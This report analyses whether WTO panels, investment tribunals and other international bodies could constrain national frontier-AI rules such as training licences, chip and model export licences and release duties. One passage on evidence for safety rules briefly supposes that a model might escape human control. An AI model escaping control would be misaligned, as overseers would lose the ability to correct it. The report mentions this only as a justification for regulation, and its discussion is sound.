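# Whether International Trade and Treaty Bodies Could Constrain National Rules on Frontier AI

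## The question, the bodies and four test measures

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that a small number of firms in two countries build these models. The governments of those countries, the United States and China, increasingly decide who may buy the chips the models need and who may use the models. These decisions affect governments and companies elsewhere, some of which will want a body outside the deciding state to review a decision. The question here is whether any international court, tribunal or treaty body could do so, and with what effect.

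The question has been practical for chips since October 2022, when the United States began requiring licences to export them. It became practical for models in 2026. Between June and November of that year, the United States required an export licence for two finished models and then lifted the requirement, China published a draft list of AI technologies that would need an export licence, and the United States widened its chip rules again.

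### Four test measures

A national rule on frontier AI can apply to training, export or deployment. The difference matters because trade treaties deal mainly with what crosses a border. Training happens inside a country, before there is a product to sell. An export rule limits what domestic sellers can supply to foreign buyers, so the likely complainant is a country that wants the product and cannot get it. A deployment rule applies to anyone who wants to sell in the home market, so the likely complainant is a foreign developer who finds the conditions unfair. This report tests every legal argument that follows on four measures: one on training, two on export and one on deployment.

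The *training licence* is a hypothetical rule that would require a permit to train a model above a set amount of computation. The nearest real text is the Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress backed by Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue the permits, and that its secretary would decide what counts as "advanced" AI and could move the threshold as the technology improved. It is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support the bill.

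Under the *chip export licence*, no one may sell advanced AI chips abroad without a permit. The latest US version took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this version adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the destinations that need a licence, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers with a US headquarters or parent. It also covers chips bound for data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

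The *model access licence* requires a developer to get a permit before giving foreigners a model or the use of it. The US Commerce Department imposed one on 12 June 2026 in a letter to a single company, Anthropic, and withdrew it on 30 June. It covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of technology regulation, files the measure under international trade, as an export ban, but a trade tribunal would have to do its own analysis to reach that classification.

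China may soon have a more general model access licence. Its draft of October 2026 covers model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the restriction would apply to core technology for models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. Deploying such a model overseas would count as an export. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The draft would add to an existing catalogue that has two grades, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controks*. Companies may not export "prohibited" technologies and need a licence to export "restricted" ones. The public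 could comment on the draft until 15 November.

The *release duty* is a condition that a developer must meet to put a model on the market, such as evaluation, documentation or access for a regulator. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties of this sort on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The United States had no federal AI statute by mid-October 2026, though proposals were plentiful. One was a draft bill from Anthropic itself. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes it as requiring tests and independent evaluation, and as letting a federal judge suspend a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives, would give the government authority to halt the deployment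 of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

Washington and Beijing justify their export rules in much the same terms. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said its November chip rule was meant to protect national security by stopping buyers from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, warned that non-state actors could use AI that writes malicious code against critical infrastructure and national defence. Anyone who challenged either country's export licence before an international body would therefore face a national security defence almost at once.

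### The bodies, and who may sue

Every body in this section has power over a state only because the state agreed to it. There is no general world court where anyone with a grievance can sue a government. A state may give standing consent when it joins an organisation, or consent only for one treaty or one case, and it can usually withdraw that consent later.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the body with the widest reach. Its 166 members (WTO, *Trading with Intelligence*, 2025) are bound by a set of agreements, chiefly the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) for goods and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) for services. Only a member can bring a case, and only against another member, so a chip buyer or an AI company has to persuade its government to act. The complaining government first asks for consultations. If they fail, it asks for a panel, normally three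 people appointed for that case alone, which reports on whether the measure complies with the agreements.

A government that opposes a panel can delay it once. The United States did so on 24 November 2026, when Brazil asked for a panel on additional US duties after consultations in September had failed. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records the American objection and the decision to return to the matter if Brazil wished. If Brazil asks a second time, the panel goes ahead unless every member present, Brazil included, opposes it. The United States therefore cannot keep the case from being heard, but it can obstruct the case's conclusion by appealing. Appeals on points of law go to the Appellate Body, which was designed as a standing court of seven but has had too few members to hear any appeals since December 2019. At the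 same November meeting, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again declined.

Regional and bilateral trade agreements, such as the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada, have their own *trade-agreement panels*. Only the parties to an agreement can use its panels. They matter for AI mainly because some of these agreements contain digital trade rules that WTO law lacks.

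Many investment treaties let a foreign company take the state in which it has invested to an *investment tribunal*, whose arbitrators the two sides appoint for that dispute. The company sues in its own name, without help from its government, and normally asks for money. Lawyers call this investor-state arbitration.

The *International Court of Justice*, the United Nations court in The Hague, decides disputes between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN General Assembly and some other UN bodies can also ask it for an advisory opinion, which is not binding.

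The *Court of Justice of the European Union*, the main court for the release duty in the AI Act, has power over the EU's member states and institutions. The European Commission or another member state can sue a member state there. A company can challenge an EU measure that concerns it directly, and national courts send the Court questions about EU law that come up in their cases.

*Bodies under AI treaties* hardly exist yet. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, open for signature since September 2024, provides for a conference of the parties, which can discuss disputes between parties but has no judges and cannot impose a decision.

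The United States and China, the two countries that build the frontier models, have no investment treaty with each other and no trade agreement with a panel that could rule on these licences. Neither accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The WTO is the only one of these bodies that already has both countries' consent to rule on a Chinese complaint about an American chip licence or an American complaint about a Chinese model licence. Other countries have more choice, depending on which treaties they have signed.

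### Degrees of constraint

"Constrain" can mean several things, and much disagreement about international law and AI comes from people who have different ones in mind.

The mildest constraint is a question in a committee. In WTO committees, members regularly ask one another to explain new regulations, sometimes while they are still in draft. The government has to give its reasons in front of its trading partners and may adjust the text, but the committee does not rule on the regulation. In her foreword to *Trading with Intelligence*, WTO Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala calls the organisation's role as a forum particularly suitable for AI, because the technology is complex and changes fast.

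A ruling goes further by finding that a measure breaks a treaty. A WTO panel can then only recommend that the losing member bring the measure into line. The national law stays in force until the national legislature or ministry changes it. Even so, a report can be useful before it binds anyone. A panel circulated its report on Türkiye's measures against Chinese electric vehicles on 28 July 2026. The two governments, which now know what the panel found, have asked for more time before WTO members adopt the report while they negotiate a settlement.

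If the loser of a WTO case does not comply, the other members can authorise retaliation. The winner may then raise tariffs, or suspend other trade benefits, to a level equivalent to the harm it has suffered. The effect depends on how much the loser sells to the winner, so a small economy has little leverage over the United States.

Investment tribunals offer compensation, which here means a money award to a company. The rule stays in force, but the state pays for it. The amount may be trivial if the rule affects one small investor, but could run to billions if it shuts a large data-centre operator out of its business.

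The strongest form of constraint is a ruling that overrides national law. Among these bodies, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can routinely do this. It can annul an EU measure, and national courts in the EU must set aside national laws that conflict with EU law.

Regulatory chill does not fit on this scale. The term describes a state weakening, delaying or dropping a rule because it fears a legal or trade dispute. It can be a very strong constraint, since the rule may never come into force. It is also hard to observe, because a ministry that abandons a draft rarely says that legal risk was the reason.

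### The claim in five premises

The claim "an international body could constrain frontier AI policy" sounds like one statement. For any given measure and any given body, it takes five:

1. **Jurisdiction.** The body has power to hear a complaint about the measure from someone who is entitled to bring it.
2. **Coverage.** The measure falls within the rules that the body applies.
3. **Breach.** The measure breaks at least one of those rules.
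4. **No exception.** Nothing in the treaty excuses the breach.
5. **Consequence.** Something follows that matters enough to make the state change the measure, or pay for it.

If Brazil challenged the US chip export licence, jurisdiction and coverage would look easy to establish, because both countries belong to the WTO and chips are goods. Breach would depend on whether a member may restrict exports in this way and whether it may restrict sales to Brazil but not to other buyers. The United States would then plead security, which is a dispute about the fourth premise. Even if Brazil won on every point, it is unclear how much a favourable report would achieve, because the United States could appeal to a court that has no judges. With the training licence, the difficulty would arise earlier, at coverage, because it is not obvious that a permit for an activity inside a country is a trade rule.

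The claim is true only if all five premises hold. Someone who gave each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it held, would have to give the whole claim only about 17 per cent. The 70 per cent is invented to show that every step can be likely while the conclusion is unlikely. But the claim is only that these bodies *could* constrain national rules, so the premises need to hold for just one of the 24 pairings of six kinds of body with four measures. For international law to constrain frontier AI policy *in general*, they would have to hold for many more.

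Regulatory chill does not fit neatly into this scheme, because a government can back down when threatened with a lawsuit it would have won. Chill requires only that officials take the premises seriously enough to worry, whether or not the premises are true.

The main camps in the debate stress different premises. Many trade lawyers hold that existing rules already apply to AI, since the agreements cover goods and services regardless of the technology behind them. This argument supports coverage but leaves open whether a national rule breaches the agreements, along with every later question. The US government has long maintained that security measures are beyond review because the security exception in the trade agreements is self-judging, meaning that only the state invoking it may assess it. Critics of trade agreements agree with the trade lawyers about coverage but fear that trade rules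 threaten regulation the public needs. Some writers on AI governance would prefer new treaties whose parties enforce common safety rules by denying chips or market access to states that break the rules or don't join.

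## When an AI rule counts as a rule about trade

If a panel finds that trade rules do not cover a measure, the case ends and the government never has to justify its policy. At the WTO, coverage depends mainly on whether the measure regulates goods, which fall under GATT, or services, which fall under GATS. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers regulations and standards for goods only. None of the three agreements mentions AI, and no government had brought a dispute about an AI measure when the WTO secretariat surveyed the field. Lawyers therefore have to argue from cases about films, recorded music and seal products.

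A country's trade obligations depend partly on whether AI is classified as a good or a service. GATT forbids most bans and quotas on imports and exports of goods, unless an exception applies. GATS requires a member to open its market only in the service sectors it has chosen to list. A government challenging an AI rule will therefore usually want AI to be classified as a good, while the government defending the rule will want it classified as a service, preferably one it never listed.

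### Chips, weights, hosted models and machines

Chips are easy to classify because they are physical objects and WTO members already treat them as goods. The Information Technology Agreement, in which 84 members take part, removes tariffs on products such as semiconductors. It does not deal with export licences, but it makes it hard to deny that chips fall under GATT. A lawyer could argue that GATS also applies to the parts of a chip rule that concern computing power, because renting out computing power is a service. The US rule of November 2026, for example, makes the need for a licence depend partly on whom a data centre serves. GATT would still apply, since the Appellate Body held in a 1997 dispute over bananas that one measure can fall under both agreements. The TBT Agreement is a poor fit because a performance threshold in an export rule determines which chips need a licence but does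 not require chips to have any particular characteristic.

Downloaded weights are much harder to classify. WTO members have argued since 1998 about whether software sent over the internet is a good or a service, without settling it. The WTO secretariat notes that the question may matter for AI, since models are software, though members have not discussed it in that context. Da Fonseca Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, adds a third possible classification, an intellectual property right, which would bring in a different WTO agreement.

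The nearest precedent is the WTO Appellate Body's 2009 report in *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products*, a case in which the United States challenged Chinese limits on who could import and distribute films, books and recordings. China argued that a cinema film is not a good, because its value lies in services such as distribution and screening and the reel is a mere accessory. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that as long as films arrive on a physical carrier, a rule on who may import them inevitably regulates who may import goods. Because that reasoning depends on the carrier, it leaves open whether a film delivered without one is a good.

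Suppose a developer wants to export a model with 2 trillion parameters, the size named in China's draft export rule. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If an employee posts the drive to Brazil, GATT applies for the same reason it applied to the film reel, but it may not apply if she sends the same file electronically. A complainant would call this distinction arbitrary because the buyer gets the same thing either way, keeps it, and can run it without further help from the seller, as with most goods. WTO rulings have also treated electricity as a good, although it is intangible. The defending government would reply that electricity has its own heading in the customs nomenclature, while a downloaded file has no heading and passes no customs post. The complainant has the stronger economic argument, but under existing rulings a GATT claim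 about downloads would be risky.

When customers use a model through an online interface, they receive only its answers, so there is much less reason to classify the model as a good. The WTO secretariat describes the development and implementation of AI as "at its core, a computer service". In 1999, the WTO's services council reported a general view that GATS covers services delivered electronically. Some doubt remains because other labels have been proposed. Kanth (2026), in *US bid for indefinite E-com moratorium threatens South economies*, quotes an unnamed digital trade expert who regards a prompt and its reply as "electronic transmissions", the category covered by a now-lapsed ban on customs duties. The same expert points out that US export control rules treat cross-border access to AI as an export. Neither label settles whether access to a model is a service, because an electronic transmission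 can still carry a service and a WTO panel does not have to adopt the terms of US export law.

A robot, car or medical scanner with AI inside is a good, and a rule on how its software must behave will usually fall under the TBT Agreement as well as GATT. Disputes are more likely over what happens after the sale. The WTO secretariat gives the example of an electric car sold with free, basic self-driving software. The owner can later pay to make the car far more autonomous. Because the upgrade comes over the internet, a rule about it could count as a rule about the car, a service, or both.

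### What the TBT Agreement means by a product rule

The TBT Agreement is the obvious agreement to apply to the release duty, if the duty falls within its scope. Da Fonseca Azevedo sets out the Appellate Body's test, under which a measure is a "technical regulation" if it applies to an identifiable product, lays down characteristics of that product and makes compliance compulsory. A release duty is compulsory by definition. Whether a model sold on its own is a "product" depends on the unsettled question about software. Whether the duty lays down product characteristics depends on what it requires. A law that requires a model to refuse certain requests changes the product, but a law that requires the developer to give a regulator documents about training does not.

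The agreement also covers production methods "related" to a product's characteristics, but members disagree about whether this includes methods that leave no trace in the finished product. In the dispute over the European Union's ban on seal products, the Appellate Body required a sufficient nexus between the method and the characteristics. It declined to draw the line between related and unrelated methods because doing so would raise "important systemic issues". A later panel, in a case about palm oil biofuel, accepted that a product's quality can be one of its characteristics. This helps the argument that safety is a characteristic of an AI model, but a panel report on biofuel is weak support for it.

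Evaluation duties might fall under the TBT Agreement in another way, because the agreement also covers procedures for checking that a product meets a requirement. A duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities and report the results does not obviously qualify if it sets no level that the model must meet, because there is then no requirement to check. Adding a pass mark would make the duty stricter and also make the agreement more likely to cover it.

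The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's TBT Committee in November 2021, and Kenya notified a code of practice for AI under the customs heading for electrical machinery. In March 2022, China used the committee to object that the Act's definition of an AI system was too broad, and to ask the EU to drop a requirement to give market surveillance authorities access to source code. The EU's notification is weak evidence that it accepts that the TBT Agreement applies, because a member loses little by notifying too much, as da Fonseca Azevedo observes. She thinks the Act's status would need a fresh look under WTO case law. Members can therefore use the mildest form of constraint, a question in a committee, while it is still unclear whether the agreement covers the rule.

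### Four modes and a list from 1991

GATS classifies trade in services by how the service reaches the customer. In mode 1, *cross-border supply*, the service crosses the border, as when a bank in São Paulo sends prompts to a model running in Virginia. In mode 2, *consumption abroad*, the customer uses the service in another country, as when a Brazilian researcher uses the model during a visit to the United States. In mode 3, *commercial presence*, the developer opens a subsidiary in Brazil and serves the bank from there. In mode 4, the developer sends an engineer to Brazil to install the system.

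Some GATS duties apply to nearly every service. The most important is the most-favoured-nation rule, which requires a member to give every other member the best treatment it gives any country. The two duties that open markets are narrower. Market access limits quotas and similar restrictions, and national treatment requires a member to treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones. A member owes these two duties only in the sectors listed in its schedule of commitments, and it makes a separate promise for each mode of supply, such as selling across the border or opening a local office. In a schedule, "none" means no limitations on access through that mode, and "unbound" means the member has promised nothing. A government can therefore guarantee foreign suppliers the right to process data for its citizens over the internet without guaranteeing them the right to open an office.

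The WTO secretariat counted 141 schedules, treating the EU's as one. Of these, 84 contain commitments on computer services, but only 53 cover the whole sector. Of the commitments on each kind of computer service, 67 per cent have no sector-specific limitation on cross-border supply and 64 per cent have none on commercial presence. So the same AI rule could breach one country's commitments but fall outside GATS's market-opening duties in a country that made none.

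Many members wrote their schedules using a provisional United Nations classification from 1991. It divides computer services into advice on installing hardware, software implementation, data processing, databases and a residual category. A hosted model fits best under data processing, since the customer sends in data and the supplier's computer processes it. But the result may be a service that has its own heading. If a model drafts a will, for example, it is unclear whether the customer has bought data processing or legal services.

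Under the classification's rules, a more specific heading takes precedence over a general one, and a mixed service falls under the heading that gives it its essential character. A product built for law firms and their clients would therefore probably count as legal services. But a single subscription to a general-purpose model can be used to draft wills, translate novels and debug software. Each specialist heading covers only part of that service, while data processing covers all of it, so the broader heading seems the better reading for most frontier models. This favours complainants, because governments have made more commitments on computer services than on most other sectors.

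*China – Publications* also suggests that a trade commitment could cover chatbots even though no government had them in mind in 1991. China's schedule listed "sound recording distribution services", which China argued meant only physical recordings such as CDs. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2009) replied on appeal that the ordinary meaning of "distribution" includes non-physical media, drawing on the earlier *US – Gambling* ruling. China also invoked a maxim that a tribunal in doubt should choose the reading that burdens a state least. The Appellate Body sided with the United States, finding the terms of the schedule "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time". Otherwise, two countries with identical entries could have different obligations only because they made their commitments in different years.

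Trade lawyers use the term "technological neutrality" for the broader idea that a promise about a service holds whatever technology delivers it. The argument is strong when only the means of delivery has changed, as in the Chinese case, where a song sent over the internet was still the same song. It is weaker when the service itself has changed too. A government could accept that its promise on legal services covers advice sent by email but deny that it covers advice produced without a lawyer. This objection has some force for regulated professions but much less for "data processing", a generic term that never implied that a human did the processing.

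A GATS challenge to the model access licence would face another obstacle, because the agreement's main duties protect foreign services and foreign suppliers. An export rule restricts a domestic supplier and hurts foreign customers, and GATS has no equivalent of GATT's general ban on export restrictions. Brazil could correctly say that an American licence for hosted models affects trade in services, but it would struggle to find a duty that America owed to Brazilian users. The claim would be weaker still for the foreign employees whom the June 2026 letter covered, since letting an employee use a tool at work is hardly the supply of a service to a customer.

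### Whether training is trade

A domestic firm that trains a model in its own data centre for its own engineers to use is not trading in services, because nothing crosses a border and nobody sells anything. A rule on that training would therefore fall outside GATS, which applies to measures "affecting trade in services". "Affecting" is a broad word, but in a dispute over Canadian car rules in 2000, the Appellate Body held that a panel must find some trade in services before asking whether the measure affects it.

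The TBT Agreement looks no more promising. A limit on computation applies to an activity, and the firm needs its permit even if the training run fails and produces no model. One could argue that computation is a production method with the nexus that the Appellate Body asked for in the seal case, because it largely determines what a model can do. But that argument applies only if a product eventually reaches the market, and this firm puts nothing on the market.

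A real training law would also apply to other firms, and a complainant would look for trade among them, preferably starting with foreign-owned laboratories. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. If Britain introduced a training licence, the United States could say that Britain was regulating an American supplier with a commercial presence, which is mode 3. Britain might answer that training is research and that supply begins only when customers get access. That answer is weak because GATS defines the supply of a service to include its production, and training a model looks very much like production if the laboratory goes on to sell access to it. Britain's argument would be stronger for a model used only inside the laboratory.

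A complainant could also make a decent argument about computing rented from abroad, but much depends on how the law is drafted. The 1991 classification has an entry for time-sharing, which means buying time on someone else's computer. If the law applied to domestic developers wherever their machines were, it would reduce what foreign data centres could sell them, and those sales are cross-border supply. If the law counted only computation inside the country, foreign data centres would gain customers and their governments would have no reason to complain. A foreign developer that rents machines inside the regulating country is less useful to a complainant, because the foreigner is again a customer, and GATS does little to protect customers.

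Training a model may also fall under the classification's headings for research and development, but a company that does its own research is not trading in research services. The headings therefore support treating a rule on training as a rule about trade where one firm trains a model for another, either across a border or through a foreign-owned subsidiary, but most frontier developers train their own models.

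GATT's national treatment rule covers domestic laws that affect the "use" of imported goods, and in most countries the chips for a large training run are imported. On this argument, the rule would cover almost any licensing requirement for AI training. But this would do little to help a country challenging the requirement, because national treatment forbids only treating imported goods worse than domestic ones, and the requirement would restrict the use of all chips alike.

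A complainant could therefore make an arguable case against the training licence under GATS, but only because the licence happens to affect foreigners. A ruling might secure better treatment for a foreign-owned laboratory or a foreign data centre, but domestic firms would still need a licence. A country whose laboratories are mostly domestically owned and train on machines at home, as the leading American ones largely do, could adopt a training licence with little legal risk under these three agreements.

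The table applies these arguments to the four test measures. "Covered" means only that the agreement applies, but a covered measure may still be lawful.

| Measure | GATT | GATS | TBT Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training licence | Arguable, through the use of imported chips, but of little value | Arguable for foreign-owned laboratories and rented foreign computing; outside for a home firm's own use | Outside |
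| Chip export licence | Covered | Arguable where the licence depends on computing services | Outside |
| Model access licence | Covered for weights on a physical carrier; arguable for downloads; outside for hosted use | Arguable: hosted use is a service, but the main duties protect foreign suppliers | Outside |
| Release duty | Covered for machines with AI inside; arguable for downloads | Covered for hosted models, with market-opening duties only in listed sectors | Covered for rules on the characteristics of machines; arguable for models sold alone |

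## Safety rules at home: discrimination and necessity

GATS, GATT and the TBT Agreement let a government decide that a technology is dangerous, but they limit how it may act on that decision. Unless an exception applies, the government may not close a service market that it has promised to open, treat foreign firms worse than its own, or restrict trade more than its aim requires.

The closest precedent is *US – Gambling*, which the Appellate Body decided in 2005. The United States had restricted online betting because it considered the service harmful, but it had unknowingly opened that sector to foreign suppliers.

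### The ban on online gambling

The main claim in the case came under Article XVI of GATS, on market access. In a sector where a member has promised access, Article XVI forbids six kinds of restriction unless the member has written them into its schedule. Four are ceilings on the number of suppliers, the value of their transactions, the quantity of their output and the number of people they employ. The other two concern the legal form of a supplier and the share of it that foreigners may own. A ceiling breaks the rule even if it applies equally to domestic firms.

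Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean state with an online betting industry, complained that American federal laws stopped its companies from taking online bets from customers in the United States. The United States replied that it had never agreed to allow this. Its schedule promised unrestricted cross-border access for "other recreational services (except sporting)", and it argued that "sporting" included gambling. The Appellate Body consulted the classification documents that members had used to draw up their schedules, which listed gambling under other recreational services, separate from sport. The United States had therefore opened its market to online betting, even if its negotiators had not intended to.

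The United States also argued that Article XVI deals with numerical limits and that its laws contained no number. The Appellate Body held that a total ban limits the number of suppliers to zero, so it works as a quota. Critics object that every safety rule bans something, even if only the unsafe version of a product, and that this reading could make ordinary regulation a breach.

After losing on market access, the United States relied on the general exceptions in Article XIV of GATS. These allow a member to take measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order, to protect human, animal or plant life or health, or to enforce other lawful regulations, for example on fraud, privacy or safety. Article XX of GATT has a similar list for goods. The United States invoked public morals and public order, arguing that remote gambling attracted organised crime, money launderers and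 children. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Soprana, 2022) recounts that the panel let each member define public morals for its own territory by its own scale of values, so the United States had little trouble with this step.

The United States had more trouble showing that the ban was "necessary". Under the test Soprana sets out, a tribunal weighs the importance of the aim, the measure's contribution to it and the measure's effect on trade. It then compares the measure with less restrictive alternatives. The defending government makes the initial case for necessity, the complainant names alternatives, and the government explains why they are inadequate. An alternative does not count if the government could not realistically adopt it, or if it would give less protection than the government has chosen. The panel had faulted the United States for not first negotiating with Antigua. The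 Appellate Body disagreed, because the outcome of such talks was uncertain. Antigua had proposed no other alternative, so the ban passed the necessity test.

The United States won on morals and on necessity but still lost under the opening clause of Article XIV, which trade lawyers call the chapeau. Under this clause, a government may not apply an otherwise excusable measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where like conditions prevail, or that serves as a disguised restriction on trade. Another American statute, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States could not show that its ban applied to those companies as it did to Antigua's. Arbitrators later allowed Antigua to retaliate.

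### A ban on dangerous capabilities

Suppose a country bans the release of any model that can substantially help someone make a biological weapon. In its schedule of trade commitments, the country has promised unrestricted cross-border access for data processing. A foreign developer whose hosted model falls under the ban persuades its own government to sue.

Under the reasoning in *China – Publications*, the country's promise probably covers the model. It is less clear whether the ban is a quota of zero. The complainant would say that the number of firms allowed to offer such a model is zero. The country would reply that any developer may enter the market after removing the capability or adding safeguards that block it, whereas an Antiguan bookmaker could not make an online bet acceptable. That reply is convincing for hosted models, and it answers the critics' worry because it distinguishes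 a rule about what suppliers must do from a rule that keeps them out. It is less convincing for downloadable weights, because users can often remove the safeguards, so the ban might exclude such releases altogether. If GATS applies to downloads at all, a complainant could call that a quota of zero.

The country would then need an exception, and protecting human life is easier to argue than protecting public morals. It could also invoke public order, but only against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. No GATS dispute had tested the life and health exception by September 2021, according to Soprana, so a panel would draw on cases about goods. In those cases, the Appellate Body has made necessity easier to prove when the aim is as important as saving lives.

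Inconsistency would again be the danger. The country might let a domestic laboratory supply the banned capability to local drug companies for vaccine research, but refuse a foreign laboratory that offers the same service with the same precautions. It may keep the research exemption, but it has to open it to foreign laboratories. Exemptions for friendly countries carry a similar risk. In 2007 Brazil lost a GATT case over retreaded tyres. It had banned their import partly because waste tyres breed mosquitoes, but had exempted its partners in the South American trade bloc Mercosur, whose tyres posed the same risk. Soprana notes that, when she wrote, no member had ever satisfied the opening clause in a GATS dispute. There have been only a handful of these disputes, but they suggest that a government drafting an AI ban should spend as much time on its exemptions as on the ban.

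### Permits, standards and product rules

Most proposals for regulating frontier AI involve permits and conditions rather than bans. A training licence is safe under Article XVI if every laboratory that meets the published conditions gets one, but not if the ministry issues a fixed number or first asks whether the market needs another laboratory, because the article lists both practices as restrictions. A limit on the computation used in training is safer, because a footnote to Article XVI exempts limits on inputs from the rule against ceilings on output, and computation is an input. The drafters were almost certainly not thinking of AI, but the footnote gives a government that wants to slow training a reason to cap computation rather than the number of laboratories.

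Article VI of GATS, on domestic regulation, sets a separate rule for licensing conditions and technical standards. Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, uses a definition of "technical standards" from WTO negotiations that covers both a service's characteristics and how it is supplied. Under that definition, a duty to keep a human in control of an AI system is a technical standard, and a duty to evaluate a model before release probably is too.

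In sectors where a member has made commitments, a complainant under Article VI must show that such a requirement undermines the commitment, that it is vague, subjective or more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service, and that nobody could reasonably have expected it when the member made the commitment. For a training licence, the last condition favours the complainant, since few people in 1994 foresaw that governments might license computation. The government could answer that everyone expected states to regulate dangerous technology, whatever form it took. Both sides would have difficulty arguing about the quality of the service, because a training licence mainly protects people who never use the model. WTO rulings give little guidance on these questions. About 70 members have since accepted further rules on licensing, which require objective and transparent criteria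 but contain no necessity test.

Where a release duty covers goods containing AI, such as robots or medical scanners, the TBT Agreement also applies. Article 2.1 forbids members from treating imported products worse than like products made domestically or in any other country. Under Article 2.2, a product rule must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, taking account of the risks of not achieving it. The listed aims include national security and human health or safety, but the list is not exhaustive. The weighing resembles that under the general exceptions, but the complainant bears the burden of proof from the start.

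Article 2.4 also requires members to base their product rules on relevant international standards that exist or are about to be completed, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the member's aim. Under Article 2.5, a rule that follows such a standard and pursues one of the listed aims is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

This duty has little application to frontier models so far. Da Fonseca Azevedo counted 31 published AI standards and 36 in preparation in 2024 at the joint committee of two global standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Their subjects include terminology, risk management, governance, testing methods and environmental impact. One of the standards, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, and outside auditors can certify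 that it does so. A complainant could call that standard relevant to a release duty, but would then have to show that the standard achieves the regulating country's aim. That would be hard, because a well-managed company can still build a model that helps someone poison people.

Without standards, governments are free for now to set their own rules. But if a standards body agreed on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities and how much danger is too much, every country that copied the standard would gain the presumption, and a stricter country would have to explain why its rules went further. Laboratories and governments with a view on how strict the standard should be therefore have good reason to join these committees early.

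### When the harm has never happened

A rule on frontier models typically aims to prevent a disaster that has not occurred, such as an epidemic started with a model's help. Experts disagree, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, about how likely such a disaster is. The WTO's agreement on food safety requires governments to base their measures on a risk assessment. GATS and the TBT Agreement do not, although panels must consider the available scientific and technical information under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement.

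In the leading case, *EC – Asbestos* (2001), the Appellate Body upheld a French ban on asbestos that Canada had challenged. Three of its holdings, which Soprana describes, would help a government defend an AI rule. The government may describe the risk in words instead of numbers, rely on a respectable minority of scientists, and choose its own level of protection, including no risk at all. A complainant can challenge how the government pursues that level of protection, but not the level itself. Suppose some experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100,000 people at 1 in 1,000, and others put it at 1 in a million. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year on the first estimate and 0.1 on the second. A panel would ask whether qualified people had used recognisable methods to reach the estimate the government relied on, and would not have to decide which estimate was right.

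The asbestos case is only partly comparable. Asbestos had already killed many people, and the parties were arguing about whether careful handling could make it safe. In the AI case, the government must first show that a danger exists, and then that its rule reduces it. Soprana gives the example of a country that requires human supervision of AI in medical diagnosis and defends the rule by comparing misdiagnosis rates. No such rates exist for engineered epidemics. The ruling on Brazil's tyres is more useful here, because the Appellate Body accepted that a government could show that its measure contributes to its goal by reasoning from hypotheses, provided it had tested them and had enough evidence for them.

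For biological weapons, a government could break the danger into hypotheses of that kind. It could test whether the model accurately answers questions that matter for making a pathogen. It could run a trial in which novices attempt harmless stand-ins for the difficult laboratory steps, some with the model and some with only a search engine. It could then measure how often the required safeguards block the model's help. These tests would not give the probability of an attack, but a panel would probably accept them as evidence that the danger is real and that the rule helps address it. The hypothesis that a model might escape human control is harder to test, since the worrying behaviour may appear only in systems more capable than those available to test. A government that relied on this danger alone would be asking a panel to accept expert reasoning supported by much less evidence.

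Even a well-prepared government would struggle with two objections. The first is that a rule on domestic release contributes little if anyone can download an equally dangerous model from abroad. The government could answer that the rule deals with one source of a risk that needs several measures. Panels have accepted that argument before, but the government would need to say what the other measures are. The second objection is that the training licence is unnecessary because the government could wait until the model exists and then test it. A complainant would name the release duty as the less restrictive alternative. The best answer is that some dangers come before release, because thieves may steal the weights or the developer may use the model internally. A government concerned only with what customers do with the model has no good answer to this objection.

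Because so much is uncertain, the burden of proof may decide the case. Under the general exceptions, the government must first show that its rule is necessary, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, the complainant would lose on the same evidence. A government that expects the scientific evidence to be evenly balanced is therefore better off if the panel treats its rule as a product regulation, even though GATS has a reputation as the more lenient agreement.

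### What studies of the EU AI Act conclude

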